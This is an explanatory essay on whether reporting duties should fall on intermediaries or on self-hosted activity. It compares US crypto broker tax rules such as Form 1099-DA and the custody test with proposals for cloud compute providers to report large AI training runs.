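# Where reporting duties should sit: intermediaries or self-hosted activity, in crypto-assets and AI compute

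## What a reporting duty is and why it is usually placed on an intermediary

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to send a public authority information about an activity. Employers, for example, must tell the tax office what they paid their staff. The law mostly places this duty on the employer, as the intermediary, although the staff know their own wages and could be required to report them instead. Governments now face the same choice over two newer activities, trading crypto-assets and training large AI models.

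Suppose a woman sells bitcoin at a profit. If an exchange holds her coins and sells them for her, it must report the sale to the US tax authority, the IRS. Regulations from the Treasury and the IRS (2024) require brokers that take possession of the assets their customers sell to report the gross proceeds of sales from 1 January 2025 and, for certain sales from 2026, the basis, which is roughly what the customer paid. If she sells the same coins from a wallet she runs herself, through software that never takes possession of them, no intermediary has to report the sale under those regulations. She owes the same tax, and the IRS learns of the sale if she reports it on her return.

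If a company rents ten thousand chips from a cloud provider and trains an AI model on them for three months, the provider has a contract, an invoice and a log of how its machines ran. A reporting duty on the provider would bring the training run to the government's notice even if the company objected. In self-hosted training, the company runs the same code on the same chips in a building it owns. It gets the same model, but no outside firm has anything to report.

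### Keys, chips and weights

A crypto-asset is an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep copies of. To move the asset, someone has to sign an instruction with a private key, which is a long secret number. Any valid signature works, no matter who made it. A wallet is the software or device that stores the keys, and whoever controls the keys has custody of the asset. An ordinary exchange controls the keys for all its customers, which makes it a custodial broker. The customers have accounts and claims on the exchange, but no keys.

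Only the user of a self-hosted wallet (also called "unhosted" in US rules) holds its keys. She can still trade through a decentralised exchange, a set of programs on the blockchain that swaps one asset for another when it receives a user's signed instruction. Her keys never leave her wallet. Software that leaves the keys with the user, or a business that offers such software, is called a non-custodial service.

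Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called an open-weight model. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers do on thousands of AI chips, processors built for the purpose, in data centres with enough power and cooling to run them. These data centres are expensive to build, so many developers rent servers from a compute provider instead, a service known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

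Regulators who want to single out the largest models need some measure of size, and the usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed reached in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose the company above has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and trains at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Using half the chips for twice as long would give the same total, so a developer cannot get under a FLOP threshold just by training more slowly.

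### Reporting, record-keeping, identification and licensing

Debates about where reporting duties should sit tend to involve four duties that are easy to confuse. For example, an exchange that checks a new customer's passport has not reported anything by doing so.

A licence is permission that a firm must get before it opens and that the state can take away. Customer identification, usually called know-your-customer or KYC, requires the firm to establish who its customer is and, in stricter forms, who owns the customer and what the service is for. Record-keeping requires the firm to store information about what happened and produce it when someone with legal authority asks. A reporting duty requires the firm to send the information without being asked.

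*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction for AI. It gives compute providers four roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and cutting off those who break the rules. It treats reporting as a related but separate obligation. It suggests that in many cases providers should disclose records only when existing law requires it, such as under a warrant, and that governments might require proactive reports only for activities such as large training runs.

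If records are kept but not reported, an investigator has to know whom to ask about. That is fine after an accident or a crime, but it is not much help to a tax office looking for sellers who declared nothing, or to a government that wants to know about a large model before its developer releases it.

A reporting duty usually comes with duties to identify customers and keep records, because otherwise the firm would not know whom it was reporting on and would have to guess at the figures. Either of those duties can exist without a reporting duty. A licensing requirement is the most restrictive of the four, because a firm without a licence may not do business at all.

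### When to burden a third party

The standard account of when the law should lean on someone other than the wrongdoer comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*. He was writing about people such as lawyers and accountants, who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to help with it, and he set a fairly high bar. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions:

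1. There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.
2. Intermediaries have too little private incentive to police it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as the friction that gatekeeping brings into an intermediary's dealings with everyone else.

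A state needs an intermediary only if it can't simply ask people directly and punish the ones who lie. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, argues that penalties work better on an established organisation, which has a reputation and assets to lose and staff who may blow the whistle, than on someone who hides, lives abroad or has no money. Hu's subject is personal data, but the distinction applies to crypto-assets and AI compute too. A large AI company looks more like the established organisation, and a retail crypto trader with a self-hosted wallet looks more like the person who is hard to punish, which suggests that the two industries may need different answers.

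Reporting also demands less of an intermediary than any of the roles Kraakman had in mind. Zittrain describes three from Kraakman's article: the whistleblower reports possible wrongdoing to the authorities, the bouncer refuses to deal with bad customers, and the chaperone watches over and influences a client over a long relationship. An exchange that files tax forms reports on all its customers and does not have to suspect anybody. Because the firm exercises no judgement, the duty is cheap to comply with and hard to fudge. But most of the people reported have presumably done nothing wrong, so Kraakman's worry about innocent third parties counts for more here than for a lawyer who turns away one crooked client.

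Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, examines a proposal to add a reporting duty to intermediaries' existing duties to prevent wrongdoing. Under the proposal, which borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, underwriters, lawyers and accountants would report suspicions about their clients to a regulator and get immunity in return. Tuch favours the idea but finds it very hard to decide how broad the immunity should be. If it is narrow, reporting is one more burden and may even hurt the firm, since a firm with suspicions on record has to investigate harder to escape liability. If it is broad, an underwriter that has reported has less reason to keep checking. This problem mostly disappears if intermediaries only have to file figures on every customer, but it returns when the law asks them to say which customers look dangerous.

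When the duty is to report rather than to prevent, the case for placing it on an intermediary rests on four premises: the intermediaries are few, they already hold the information, they have less reason to hide it than the person they report on, and users cannot easily do without them. The first premise concerns administration and is not on Kraakman's list. The other three are versions of his third and fourth conditions. Where all four hold, there is an intermediary chokepoint, a small set of firms through which much of the activity passes. Any of the premises can fail while the others hold, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

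### Few reporters

An authority can closely supervise a small number of intermediaries, each serving many customers. Heim and colleagues make this argument for compute providers. A provider typically serves several AI companies and can tell from the scale of customers' usage which ones warrant a regulator's attention. There are also far fewer providers able to support the most advanced models than banks that already run know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

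When the premise fails, the state gains little from involving a third party. Lederman (2010), in *Reducing Information Gaps to Reduce the Tax Gap*, ranks decentralised reporting last, especially between people who are not at arm's length. Her example is a requirement that recipients of large gifts report them. The recipients are about as numerous as the givers, each files rarely, and they are quite likely to be the givers' family.

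The work that reporting by intermediaries saves the authority depends on how few intermediaries there are relative to the people carrying out the activity. If those people are themselves a small group, the saving is much smaller. In tax, *Closing the Tax Information Gap* (Blank and Glogower, 2024) compares a 2021 proposal for reporting by banks with a model in which high-end taxpayers report information themselves. The developers of the largest AI models are also a small group, and some of them own their hardware.

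### Information already in hand

An exchange knows the date and price of a sale because it carried out the sale. A compute provider knows how many chips a customer rented, of which type and for how long, because it charges for them. Those are three of the four factors in the training-compute formula. To get the fourth, utilisation, someone has to check how the hardware ran or make an estimate. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider can probably tell from billing information and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job used. To learn what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

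If an intermediary has only part of the information, its report to the authority is accurate but not very useful. Lederman's example is the rule that online auction sites such as eBay report the gross receipts of their high-volume sellers. Tax is due on the gain, but only the seller knows, if anyone does, what the goods originally cost, so she expects the rule to reduce unpaid tax very little. Crypto exchanges have a similar problem when a customer buys coins elsewhere and transfers them in from her own wallet, because the exchange doesn't know what she paid. Likewise, if a developer splits a training run between two providers, each provider has a correct figure for only half of it.

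The law can respond by requiring the intermediary to find out what it does not already know. Complying is then no longer a light burden, and the firm becomes something of an investigator.

### Less reason to hide it

An intermediary could agree on a false figure with its employee or customer and share the savings. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) starts from this problem. In its model, a firm has N employees and the government taxes wages at a flat rate τ. The firm and its employees decide together what the real wages are and what they will all report, and the government learns the truth only if one of them reveals it. If everyone can promise never to talk, they report zero wages and pay no tax, so third-party reporting achieves nothing.

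The promise is the weak point. Give each employee a small probability ε of exposing the true books, after a quarrel with the boss, from a bad conscience, or by mistake. The probability that nobody does so is (1 − ε)^N. Hiding a dollar of wages saves τ, and exposure costs τ(1 + θ), where θ is the fine as a share of the evaded tax. Cheating therefore pays only as long as

(1 − ε)^N > θ / (1 + θ)

The left side shrinks with every new hire, so beyond a certain size the firm reports honestly. For example, with a 1% chance of exposure per employee and a fine equal to the evaded tax, cheating stops paying at 69 employees. If the fine is only a fifth of the tax, it stops paying at 179. This works without heavy penalties or frequent audits, but it requires accurate records, so that there is something to expose. Large firms can hardly operate without such records.

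So the honesty comes from numbers and paperwork, and the firm need not be especially virtuous. *Information Matters in Tax Enforcement* (Lederman and Dugan, 2020) argues that firms are not inherently compliant, and that they comply more when individuals report on them. It rebuts the view that tax systems work because firms are places where people cooperate under the rule of law. Its argument fits the model well, and also the broad finding that tax compliance is far better where third parties report.

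Crypto exchanges and compute providers report on customers, though, and each customer sees only her own account. Kleven and colleagues work through this case too. If each person knows only her own figures, the firm can get away with hiding a limited number of people, and it will choose those with the most money at stake. In a very large firm, those few are a tiny share of the total. That is reassuring for an exchange with a huge number of small accounts, but less so for a compute provider, where a handful of customers may account for most of the training that a regulator cares about, and hiding one could conceal a large part of it. Kleven and colleagues see something similar in big companies' illegal tax shelters, where a few key accountants know the secret and the tax savings are very large for each person who knows. A big training run probably has more witnesses than a tax shelter, on both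 sides of the contract, which would make it harder to hide.

But intermediaries also have a financial incentive to be lenient because, as Tuch points out, they depend on the clients they monitor for revenue. The incentive is strongest where one client brings in much of that revenue. In the extreme case, the intermediary and the user are the same company. Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do. They want the duties to cover internal use as well, so that a company cannot avoid them by declining to call itself a customer. That seems right, but a company using its own machines would still be reporting on itself.

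### No easy way around

Kraakman's third condition is that gatekeepers are effective whatever alternatives the market offers wrongdoers. A wrongdoer can use a different intermediary or none at all. Those who want a different one can, as Hu notes, look for a gatekeeper who is less vigilant or easier to corrupt, or go to a black market. For compute, the obvious choice is a provider in a country with laxer rules, which is why Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

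The appeal of self-hosting depends mostly on its cost. Anyone can install a self-hosted wallet in a few minutes, whereas a data centre able to train a leading model needs land, power, cooling and tens of thousands of chips. The premise that users need an intermediary therefore starts out much weaker for crypto-assets than for AI, except in the case of developers rich enough to build their own data centres.

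Displacement, the movement of activity from places where firms report it to places where they do not, also does harm out of proportion to its volume, because the people with the most to hide have the strongest motive to leave. An authority could still receive reports on most of the activity and miss the part it set up the duty to find.

Copyright enforcement has already faced this problem. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose software let people swap files directly, but Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical impact on the distribution and use of such software. The newest file-sharing networks often had no central service to shut down. Zittrain expected those whose interests were threatened to turn to the software's developers and ask for programs that someone could recall or modify after installation. He considered developers less palatable intermediaries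 than the old ones. The alternative is to put the duty on the users themselves, which means a great many people reporting on their own affairs in the case of self-hosted wallets, but a small number of companies in the case of self-hosted training of the largest models, at least as long as Heim and colleagues are right about who can afford the hardware.

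## Custody as the test of who must report

A crypto sale can involve one firm that made the seller's wallet, another that runs the website where she looks up prices, and a third that turns her coins into dollars. The US tax regulations of June 2024 (Treasury Decision 10000, or T.D. 10000, in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2024) put the reporting duty on the firm that takes possession of the coins.

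### Who counts as a custodial broker

T.D. 10000 covers four kinds of business:

- Custodial trading platforms, which are the ordinary exchanges where customers have accounts.
- Hosted-wallet providers, which store keys for their customers, as long as they also sell coins on the customers' instructions.
- Kiosks, often called crypto ATMs, which swap coins for cash or for other coins.
- Payment processors that receive coins from a buyer and pay a merchant.

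Holding a customer's crypto-assets does not by itself require a hosted-wallet provider to report. An agent has to report a sale only if it would ordinarily know the gross proceeds. One commenter asked Treasury to exempt wallet providers that can't tell what their customers' transactions are for, and Treasury replied that they did not need an exemption because they had no duty to report without that knowledge. So if a customer tells her wallet provider to send two bitcoin to an address, and the provider doesn't know whether this is a sale, a gift or a transfer to her other wallet, it does not have to report the transaction.

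A reporting duty can also fall on someone who never holds the crypto. Real-estate closing agents already reported house sales, and from 2026 they must also report any crypto the buyer pays with, even if it goes straight from the buyer's wallet to the seller's. The duty applies if the agent knows, or ordinarily would know, that the buyer is paying in crypto, for example because the contract sets the price in bitcoin.

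Treasury, then, needs an intermediary to know about the sale, and custody is a convenient sign that it does. A firm that holds a customer's coins and sells them for her almost certainly knows the sale price. Custody is probably also easier to check than knowledge, because an auditor can find out who controls the keys, whereas a dispute about what a website operator "would ordinarily know" could last years.

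Two custodial brokers may handle the same sale, as when a wallet provider takes a customer's order and places it with a trading platform. The broker that first credits the proceeds to the customer must report the sale, because it is best placed to withhold tax if the customer has not given a taxpayer number. The other broker is exempt only if it has obtained a signed certificate that the first is a US digital asset broker. Some commenters wanted brokers to be able to judge this from a firm's name and public information, which is known as the eye-ball test. Treasury refused because then neither broker might report.

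### Why Treasury started with custodians

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 extended the definition of a broker to anyone paid for "regularly providing any service effectuating transfers of digital assets" on another person's behalf, whether or not they had custody of the assets. Treasury's August 2023 proposal would accordingly have covered businesses that facilitated a sale and were in a position to know who was selling and what kind of transaction it was, including some that only gave users access to automated trading programs.

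Treasury received over 44,000 written comments. Many said that non-custodial services had never collected their customers' names and had no systems for doing so. Many others predicted that such a broad definition would drive the industry offshore.

Treasury responded by splitting the project in two. According to the IRS bulletin, custodial brokers and firms that trade with customers on their own account carry out "a substantial majority" of digital asset transactions, so settling the harder cases first would have delayed reports on most of the market. Reports from these firms would also let the IRS concentrate on the people most likely to have under-reported. The rules were easier to apply to custodians because anti-money-laundering rules generally required them to verify their customers already, and many had filed tax reports on customers' sales before the new regulations existed.

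Treasury rejected outright the argument that non-custodial services should be exempt, and promised separate rules for them. It issued those rules in December 2024, and Congress repealed them in 2025. So the custody test began as a scheduling decision, and it remains because of the repeal.

A custody test leaves out the transactions behind one of Treasury's own reasons for wanting reports. T.D. 10000 argues that crypto-assets raise special compliance concerns because owners can easily hold and move them without an intermediary, including to offshore destinations. Starting with custodians makes sense for covering the most sales soonest, but much less sense for addressing people who avoid intermediaries on purpose.

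### FinCEN's similar line

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, had drawn a similar line five years earlier. Its May 2019 guidance explains which crypto businesses are money transmitters and must therefore register, check their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. For wallets, FinCEN looks at four things: who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has total independent control over the value.

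The provider of a hosted wallet controls the user's crypto-assets. With an unhosted wallet, the user keeps that control, and supplying the software does not by itself make the company that wrote it a money transmitter.

T.D. 10000 defines the same two terms by how the keys are stored. A hosted wallet is a custodial service that electronically stores private keys to assets held for others, and an unhosted wallet is a non-custodial way of storing the user's own keys. For an ordinary exchange or phone wallet app, storage and control lead to the same classification. This overlap is much of the practical case for the custody test, because most firms that have to file tax forms already had to know their customers' names. But a firm can store a key without being able to spend anything with it, and then the two definitions may classify the wallet differently.

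### A wallet with three keys

Some wallets have three keys and need any two of them to move the coins. Suppose the user keeps one on her phone and one in a safe, and a firm holds the third. The firm can help her if she loses her phone, but it cannot move her coins alone, and she can move them without the firm.

Under T.D. 10000, an asset is held in a wallet if the wallet stores the private keys "necessary to transfer control" of it. A firm with only one of three keys cannot transfer control alone, so it does not seem to hold the coins. FinCEN's 2019 guidance is more explicit. A provider that only adds a second authorising key to the user's own is not a money transmitter, but it becomes one if it records the value in its own accounts or has total independent control of it.

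The definitions in T.D. 10000 do not mention shared keys, so it is unclear how they apply to some wallets. If moving coins takes two of three keys, and the user holds one while two unrelated firms hold the others, none of them can move the coins alone. But if the two firms have the same owner, they can move the coins without the user, and it would be strange to call the wallet unhosted.

It is also unclear whether the firm with one key must report if it arranges sales as well. If it quotes the user a price, finds a buyer and adds its signature, it looks a lot like an agent that knows the gross proceeds, and the clause on agents does not require it to hold keys. But Treasury's explanation of the regulations limits them to businesses that take possession, apart from the closing agents. The firm would be wise to ask the IRS for a ruling before relying on that explanation.

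### A firm that can recover a key but not spend

A recovery service might keep an encrypted copy of a user's key that only the user can unlock. On a literal reading of the definition, the firm "electronically stores" a private key, as a hosted wallet provider does. But the definition also requires the service to be custodial, without saying what makes it so, and a copy that the firm cannot use is a weak form of custody. FinCEN's test is easier to apply, because a firm that cannot spend the coins does not have independent control of them.

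T.D. 10000 has an express exclusion for businesses that only sell hardware or license software whose "sole function" is to let people control their keys. A firm that also offers key recovery can't be sure it qualifies, because recovery may count as an additional function. Losing the exclusion wouldn't by itself make the firm a broker. It would still have to take part in sales, and a firm that only restores lost keys never learns what anyone sold or for how much. The doubt matters only when the company that recovers the keys also sells coins for its users, as an all-in-one wallet app might well do.

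### A payment processor that never takes title

Buying something with crypto counts as a sale of the crypto, so the buyer may owe tax on a gain. T.D. 10000 gives the example of a buyer who purchases $6,000 of merchandise from an online shop. She agrees to the payment processor's terms, which allow the processor to verify her identity, and sends 6,000 units of a digital asset to an address the processor controls. The processor pays the shop $6,000 in cash and must report the buyer's sale of the asset.

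The definition depends on receiving the asset, so it does not matter whether the processor ever owned those 6,000 units. It applies even when the processor passes the same units on to the merchant. A processor therefore cannot avoid the definition by writing into its terms that title stays with the buyer.

A payment processor has nothing to report if the coins go directly from the buyer to the merchant and it only tells the buyer where to send them, perhaps guaranteeing the exchange rate for a short time. The 2023 proposal would have covered such arrangements, but Treasury set them aside along with the other non-custodial services. The buyer's tax position is the same either way, so a small change in the payment's route determines whether the IRS learns of the transaction.

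The duty also applies only if the processor has an arrangement with the buyer under which it may check her identity, and knows, or would ordinarily know, that the payment is a sale and what the proceeds are. The definition leaves unclear whether a processor has received coins that pass through an automatic program on the blockchain that the processor wrote but can't stop or redirect.

### A foreign exchange with US customers

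An exchange based abroad may hold an American's keys, carry out her sales, and know her name and the price of each one. It meets the custody test, but the IRS bulletin states that non-US digital asset brokers are not currently subject to reporting under the regulations. The IRS's *Understanding your Form 1099-DA* warns taxpayers that customers of foreign brokers may not receive a form but must still report their taxable transactions.

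FinCEN's rules, by contrast, apply to any money transmitter that does business wholly or in substantial part within the United States, wherever it is located. The same exchange may therefore have to file suspicious transaction reports with the US government but no tax forms.

When a reporting duty stops at the border, customers can easily move their activity beyond it. A customer who wants to avoid Form 1099-DA can open an account with an exchange in another country instead of learning to look after her own keys. Treasury plans to close this gap through the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), an international scheme under which exchanges report to their own countries' tax authorities, which then share the information with each other.

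### What the form shows

The broker sends Form 1099-DA to the IRS and gives the customer a statement with the same information. The form normally reports each sale separately, because the customer calculates her gain sale by sale. It lists the gross proceeds in dollars and the general type of payment she received, such as cash, another digital asset or property, but not the specific item. Swapping one coin for another counts as a sale, whereas the older rules for securities cover only sales for cash. Brokers don't file the form for customers that are charities, banks or most types of corporation.

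A broker must report basis only if the customer acquired the asset through that same broker on or after 1 January 2026. This duty began a year after the duty to report gross proceeds. It does not cover coins bought in 2021, no matter when the customer sells them.

Suppose she buys a bitcoin for $30,000 on one exchange, moves it to a self-hosted wallet, and later sells it for $90,000 on another exchange. The second exchange reports $90,000, although her gain is $60,000. If she declares nothing, the IRS can see that she left out a sale but not how much tax she owes. If she declares a basis of $80,000, nothing on the form shows that this is wrong. The start date will matter less as people sell their old coins, but coins that have moved between firms or through self-hosted wallets will continue to cause this problem.

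### Small sales

Most sales have no minimum size for reporting. Treasury made exceptions for assets and transactions where it expected little gain, or where the burden seemed out of proportion.

Stablecoins, which are designed to keep the same value as a currency such as the dollar, have an annual reporting threshold of $10,000. It applies to all of a customer's accounts with one broker combined, so she can't stay under it by opening a second account there, though she could by using a second broker. Above $10,000, the broker may report a yearly total for each stablecoin instead of every sale. Under this option, the broker doesn't have to report exchanges of stablecoins for other kinds of crypto-asset, on the theory that any gain will show up when the customer sells what she received. Treasury took the $10,000 figure from an existing rule on reporting large cash payments.

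Sales through payment processors and sales of certain non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique digital items such as artworks, have an annual reporting threshold of $600, according to The Tax Adviser's *Navigating the Form 1099-DA reporting maze*. Brokers that use the optional reporting methods for stablecoins and NFTs can also leave out basis and acquisition dates, according to JD Supra's *Tax Folks Update*.

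Commenters asked for a general threshold too, and one argued that it could help keep people from moving their coins into self-hosted wallets, beyond the reach of reporting. Treasury rejected the idea because a per-sale threshold would encourage customers to split large sales into small ones, and brokers would often lack the information to stop them. An exemption for small brokers would be just as easy to manipulate. These are good administrative reasons, but they don't address the concern about self-hosted wallets, since someone who sells $200 of bitcoin a year may well find self-custody less trouble than tax forms.

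### What brokers keep but do not send

For sales recorded on a blockchain, the 2023 proposal would also have made brokers report the transaction identifier (a string of characters that identifies one transfer) and the address the coins came from. Many blockchains are public, so anyone with a person's address can look up everything that address has sent or received. Commenters objected that the forms would expose people's spending and, if criminals intercepted them, provide a list of targets for extortion.

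Treasury dropped the requirement to report the identifiers and addresses, but brokers must still collect them and keep them for seven years from the form's due date. For a sale in 2026, the form is due on 31 March 2027 and the customer's tax return on 15 April 2027. If the return omits a substantial amount of income, the IRS usually has six years from the return's due date to assess the tax, until 15 April 2033. A six-year record-keeping period would end about two weeks before that deadline.

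This is a sensible compromise. Form 1099-DA gives the IRS the customer's name, so the agency can ask the broker for the addresses if the customer refuses to provide them in an audit. The requirement does not apply to sales under the special methods for stablecoins, NFTs and payments, so there are fewer records of those sales. Treasury has also said it may reconsider if abuses hamper enforcement.

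### The first filing season

Brokers had until 17 February 2026 to send customers the first Forms 1099-DA, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Crypto owners, get ready now for Form 1099-DA reporting*. The forms covered 2025 sales, and reporting the basis was optional. The IRS had promised not to penalise brokers for mistakes on these forms if they made a good-faith effort to file correctly and on time.

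It had also excused some types of transaction until further guidance. Brokers need not report when customers lend coins, sell them short, or lock them up to help run a blockchain (staking). They also need not report deposits into the pools that decentralised exchanges trade from, or "wrapping", in which someone exchanges a coin for a version that works on another blockchain. The exception does not cover rewards customers earn from these activities.

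Bloomberg Government's *First Batch of Tax Forms for Crypto Transactions Sow Confusion* (2025) predicted a confusing tax season, partly because state rules might differ from federal ones. Some of the confusion came from the IRS, whose published answers to brokers' questions conflicted with the form's instructions about where to enter an artist's first sale of an NFT, according to The Tax Adviser. A broker that had read only the instructions could report the same proceeds twice.

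CryptoSlate's *The IRS may see your crypto sale before you can prove what you actually owe* warned about the missing basis, which was probably a bigger nuisance for most customers. On its page for taxpayers, the IRS tells them to calculate their basis before filing, to take errors up with the broker because the IRS can't correct the form, and not to delay their returns while they wait.

The 2026 filing season tested whether brokers could produce the forms more than whether the forms could help identify people who underreported gains. Most forms did not include basis, so a gap between the proceeds on a form and the gain on a return did not necessarily mean that the taxpayer had cheated.

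The rules are stricter for sales made in 2026, which brokers will report in 2027. Brokers must now report basis for assets that customers bought through them in 2026, and the good-faith relief from penalties applied only to 2025 sales. *Form 1099-DA Instructions for Tax Year 2026*, from the tax-filing software company TaxBandits, reports that the IRS has finalised the instructions for that year. However, the IRS had excused brokers from withholding tax on 2025 sales when customers failed to supply a taxpayer number, and in June 2025 it extended that relief to 2026 sales.

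The IRS has also proposed to make the forms cheaper to deliver. CryptoSlate reported in March 2026 that, under the proposal, an exchange could require new customers to consent to electronic forms and could close the accounts of customers who refused. A customer whose account was closed would have to find another exchange or hold her own keys. If she held her own keys, her later sales might never appear on a Form 1099-DA.

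## Extending the duty to services that never hold the asset

The custody test is narrower than the 2021 statute Treasury was implementing. Lawmakers and regulators have tried other tests, which would also cover websites, wallet apps and trading programs that never hold users' keys. In December 2024 Treasury applied one of these tests to decentralised finance (DeFi), the part of the industry where people trade through automated programs and keep their own keys. Congress cancelled the rule less than four months later.

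### Effectuating a transfer

The tax code counted dealers, barter exchanges and middlemen as brokers before crypto existed. The 2021 infrastructure act added people paid to provide services "effectuating transfers" of digital assets for others.

Many commenters told Treasury that to effectuate something is to cause it, and that a firm without the keys can't cause a transfer. Treasury responded in the preamble to its December 2024 rule, the IRS's *Gross Proceeds Reporting by Brokers That Regularly Provide Services Effectuating Digital Asset Sales* (2024). It pointed out that Congress wrote "any service effectuating transfers", not "any person who effectuates transfers", and concluded that the clause covers a firm that supplies what the customer uses to make the transfer. It also argued that agents were already brokers under the older wording, so a new clause limited to agents would have added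 nothing.

The legislative history is less clear. Senator Mark Warner described the targets as exchanges, hosted-wallet providers "or other agents". Senator Pat Toomey complained that the definition covered miners and others who never control a consumer's assets and don't have the information to fill in a tax form. Commenters cited Toomey as evidence that Congress meant only custodians, although he was objecting that the text went further. The Senate also considered an amendment that would have changed the wording to a person who "regularly effectuates transfers" and made clear that people who only validate transactions, or only sell wallet hardware or software, were not brokers. The amendment failed for reasons unrelated to the definition.

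Treasury probably has the better reading of the text, but on that reading the clause has no obvious limit. A trade on a decentralised exchange needs the website that prepares it, the program that executes it and the computers that record it, and all of them provide a service that helps bring about the transfer. One commenter proposed covering only the participant without whom the trade could not happen. Treasury replied that this describes nearly all of them. So the statute lets Treasury require reports from services that never hold the asset, but Treasury needs another way to choose which ones must report.

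### Being in a position to know

The August 2023 proposal started with an even broader category, any service that "directly or indirectly effectuates" a sale, such as matching orders, finding the best price or holding assets in escrow. It then limited the duty to providers in a position to know the seller's identity and the kind of sale.

The words "in a position to" matter because, if the law covers only firms that actually know their customers, a firm can avoid the duty by never asking who they are. Under the 2023 proposal, a website that deliberately collected no names could still be a broker if it was able to collect them.

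But almost anyone who runs a website can add a form that asks for a name, so the test depends heavily on how much redesign the law may expect. Commenters also worried about the word "indirectly", which arguably covered web browsers, smartphone manufacturers and internet service providers. Treasury said it had never meant to include them, agreed that the wording was too broad, and narrowed it in the final rule.

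### Control or sufficient influence

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, says in its 2021 guidance that people who keep "control or sufficient influence" over a decentralised finance (DeFi) arrangement may count as service providers if they also provide or actively facilitate a covered service. This applies even if the arrangement seems decentralised. Creators, owners and operators are the most likely to qualify. For example, some trading programs have an administration key that lets its holder change the software after launch. A founder who kept that key could be covered without running a website or holding customers' coins.

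The OECD's CARF combines this idea with the American verb "effectuate". It covers businesses, including those run by individuals, that provide services "effectuating Exchange Transactions" for customers. Making a trading platform available is one way to do that, and the OECD confirmed in September 2024 that the platform need not be custodial. CARF's commentary uses FATF's phrase to limit this rule. A business makes a platform available only to the extent that it has enough control or influence over it to carry out the required checks and reports.

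That limit avoids ordering someone to change a program that nobody can change, but it requires a factual inquiry into every platform. If the holders of a voting token can change the fees and the founders own 15% of the tokens, two tax authorities could easily disagree about whether the founders have "sufficient influence". According to the IRS preamble, FATF reported in June 2024 that nearly half of the jurisdictions it surveyed required certain DeFi arrangements to have a licence or register. That figure covers only legal requirements, so we can't infer from it how many arrangements actually registered.

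The European Union adopted CARF through a 2023 directive known as DAC8. Providers have had to collect data since 1 January 2026, and member states must first exchange it by 30 September 2027. DAC8 takes many of its terms from the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), the EU's licensing law for the industry. According to its preamble, MiCA covers services that firms perform partly in a decentralised manner, but not those "provided in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". The EU has therefore made no general exception for non-custodial services, but a platform's operators have an incentive to describe it as fully decentralised.

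### The three layers in T.D. 10021

Treasury's rule of December 2024, T.D. 10021, began with how people sell shares. A broker takes the customer's order, an exchange finds a buyer, and a clearing organisation moves the shares and the money. All of them help to carry out the sale, but the tax regulations make only the broker report. Treasury then looked for the equivalent of the broker in a DeFi trade, which typically goes like this:

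1. The user connects her self-hosted wallet to a website or app, which shows her what she can swap her coins for and at what rate.
2. She enters an order and confirms it. The software turns the order into coded instructions that specify how much leaves her wallet, what comes back, the fee, and which trading program will make the swap.
3. Her wallet shows her the instructions. She signs them with her private key, and the wallet sends them to the network.
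4. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the blockchain, puts the transaction into a block. As it does so, the trading program runs and swaps the coins.

Treasury's model puts the website and its order software in the interface layer, the trading program in the application layer, and the validators in the settlement layer. Treasury took the model from academic descriptions of DeFi, some of which have five layers, but three were enough for its purpose.

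Treasury placed the duty on the interface layer alone. Interface providers deal directly with customers, often under terms the customer accepts, so they are in the best position to ask for a name and taxpayer number. They are also usually companies or individuals that the IRS can find, and they can change their software to comply. Operators of trading programs are harder to identify, and commenters had argued that some programs have no operator and cannot be altered. Treasury doubted part of this, observing that developers can often replace an "immutable" program with a new one, but placing the duty on interfaces meant it did not have to settle the question.

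Under the rule, such a firm was a trading front-end service provider. In Deloitte's summary, the service receives and processes orders through a user interface that lets customers send order details to the blockchain for a trading program to act on. The provider also had to be one that would ordinarily know the nature of the transaction. Treasury distinguished these front-end services from what it called basic wallet services, which were all that a wallet provided if it only stored keys and signed transactions. A wallet with a built-in swap feature provided both.

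Front-end providers would have filed the same Form 1099-DA as custodial brokers. They were to report sales from 1 January 2027, according to RegFollower. EY's *Final regulations released on DeFi reporting and sales of digital assets* (2025) describes relief from penalties and backup withholding during 2027 and 2028.

### Why an interface might be a broker

Whether a firm counts as a broker for shares has never depended on whether it holds them. A hedge fund may keep its shares with one firm and send its orders to another that charges less, and the second firm is still a broker. Treasury argued that a crypto trading website does the same job as that second firm, since it shows customers their options, takes their orders and puts them into a form that the rest of the market can execute.

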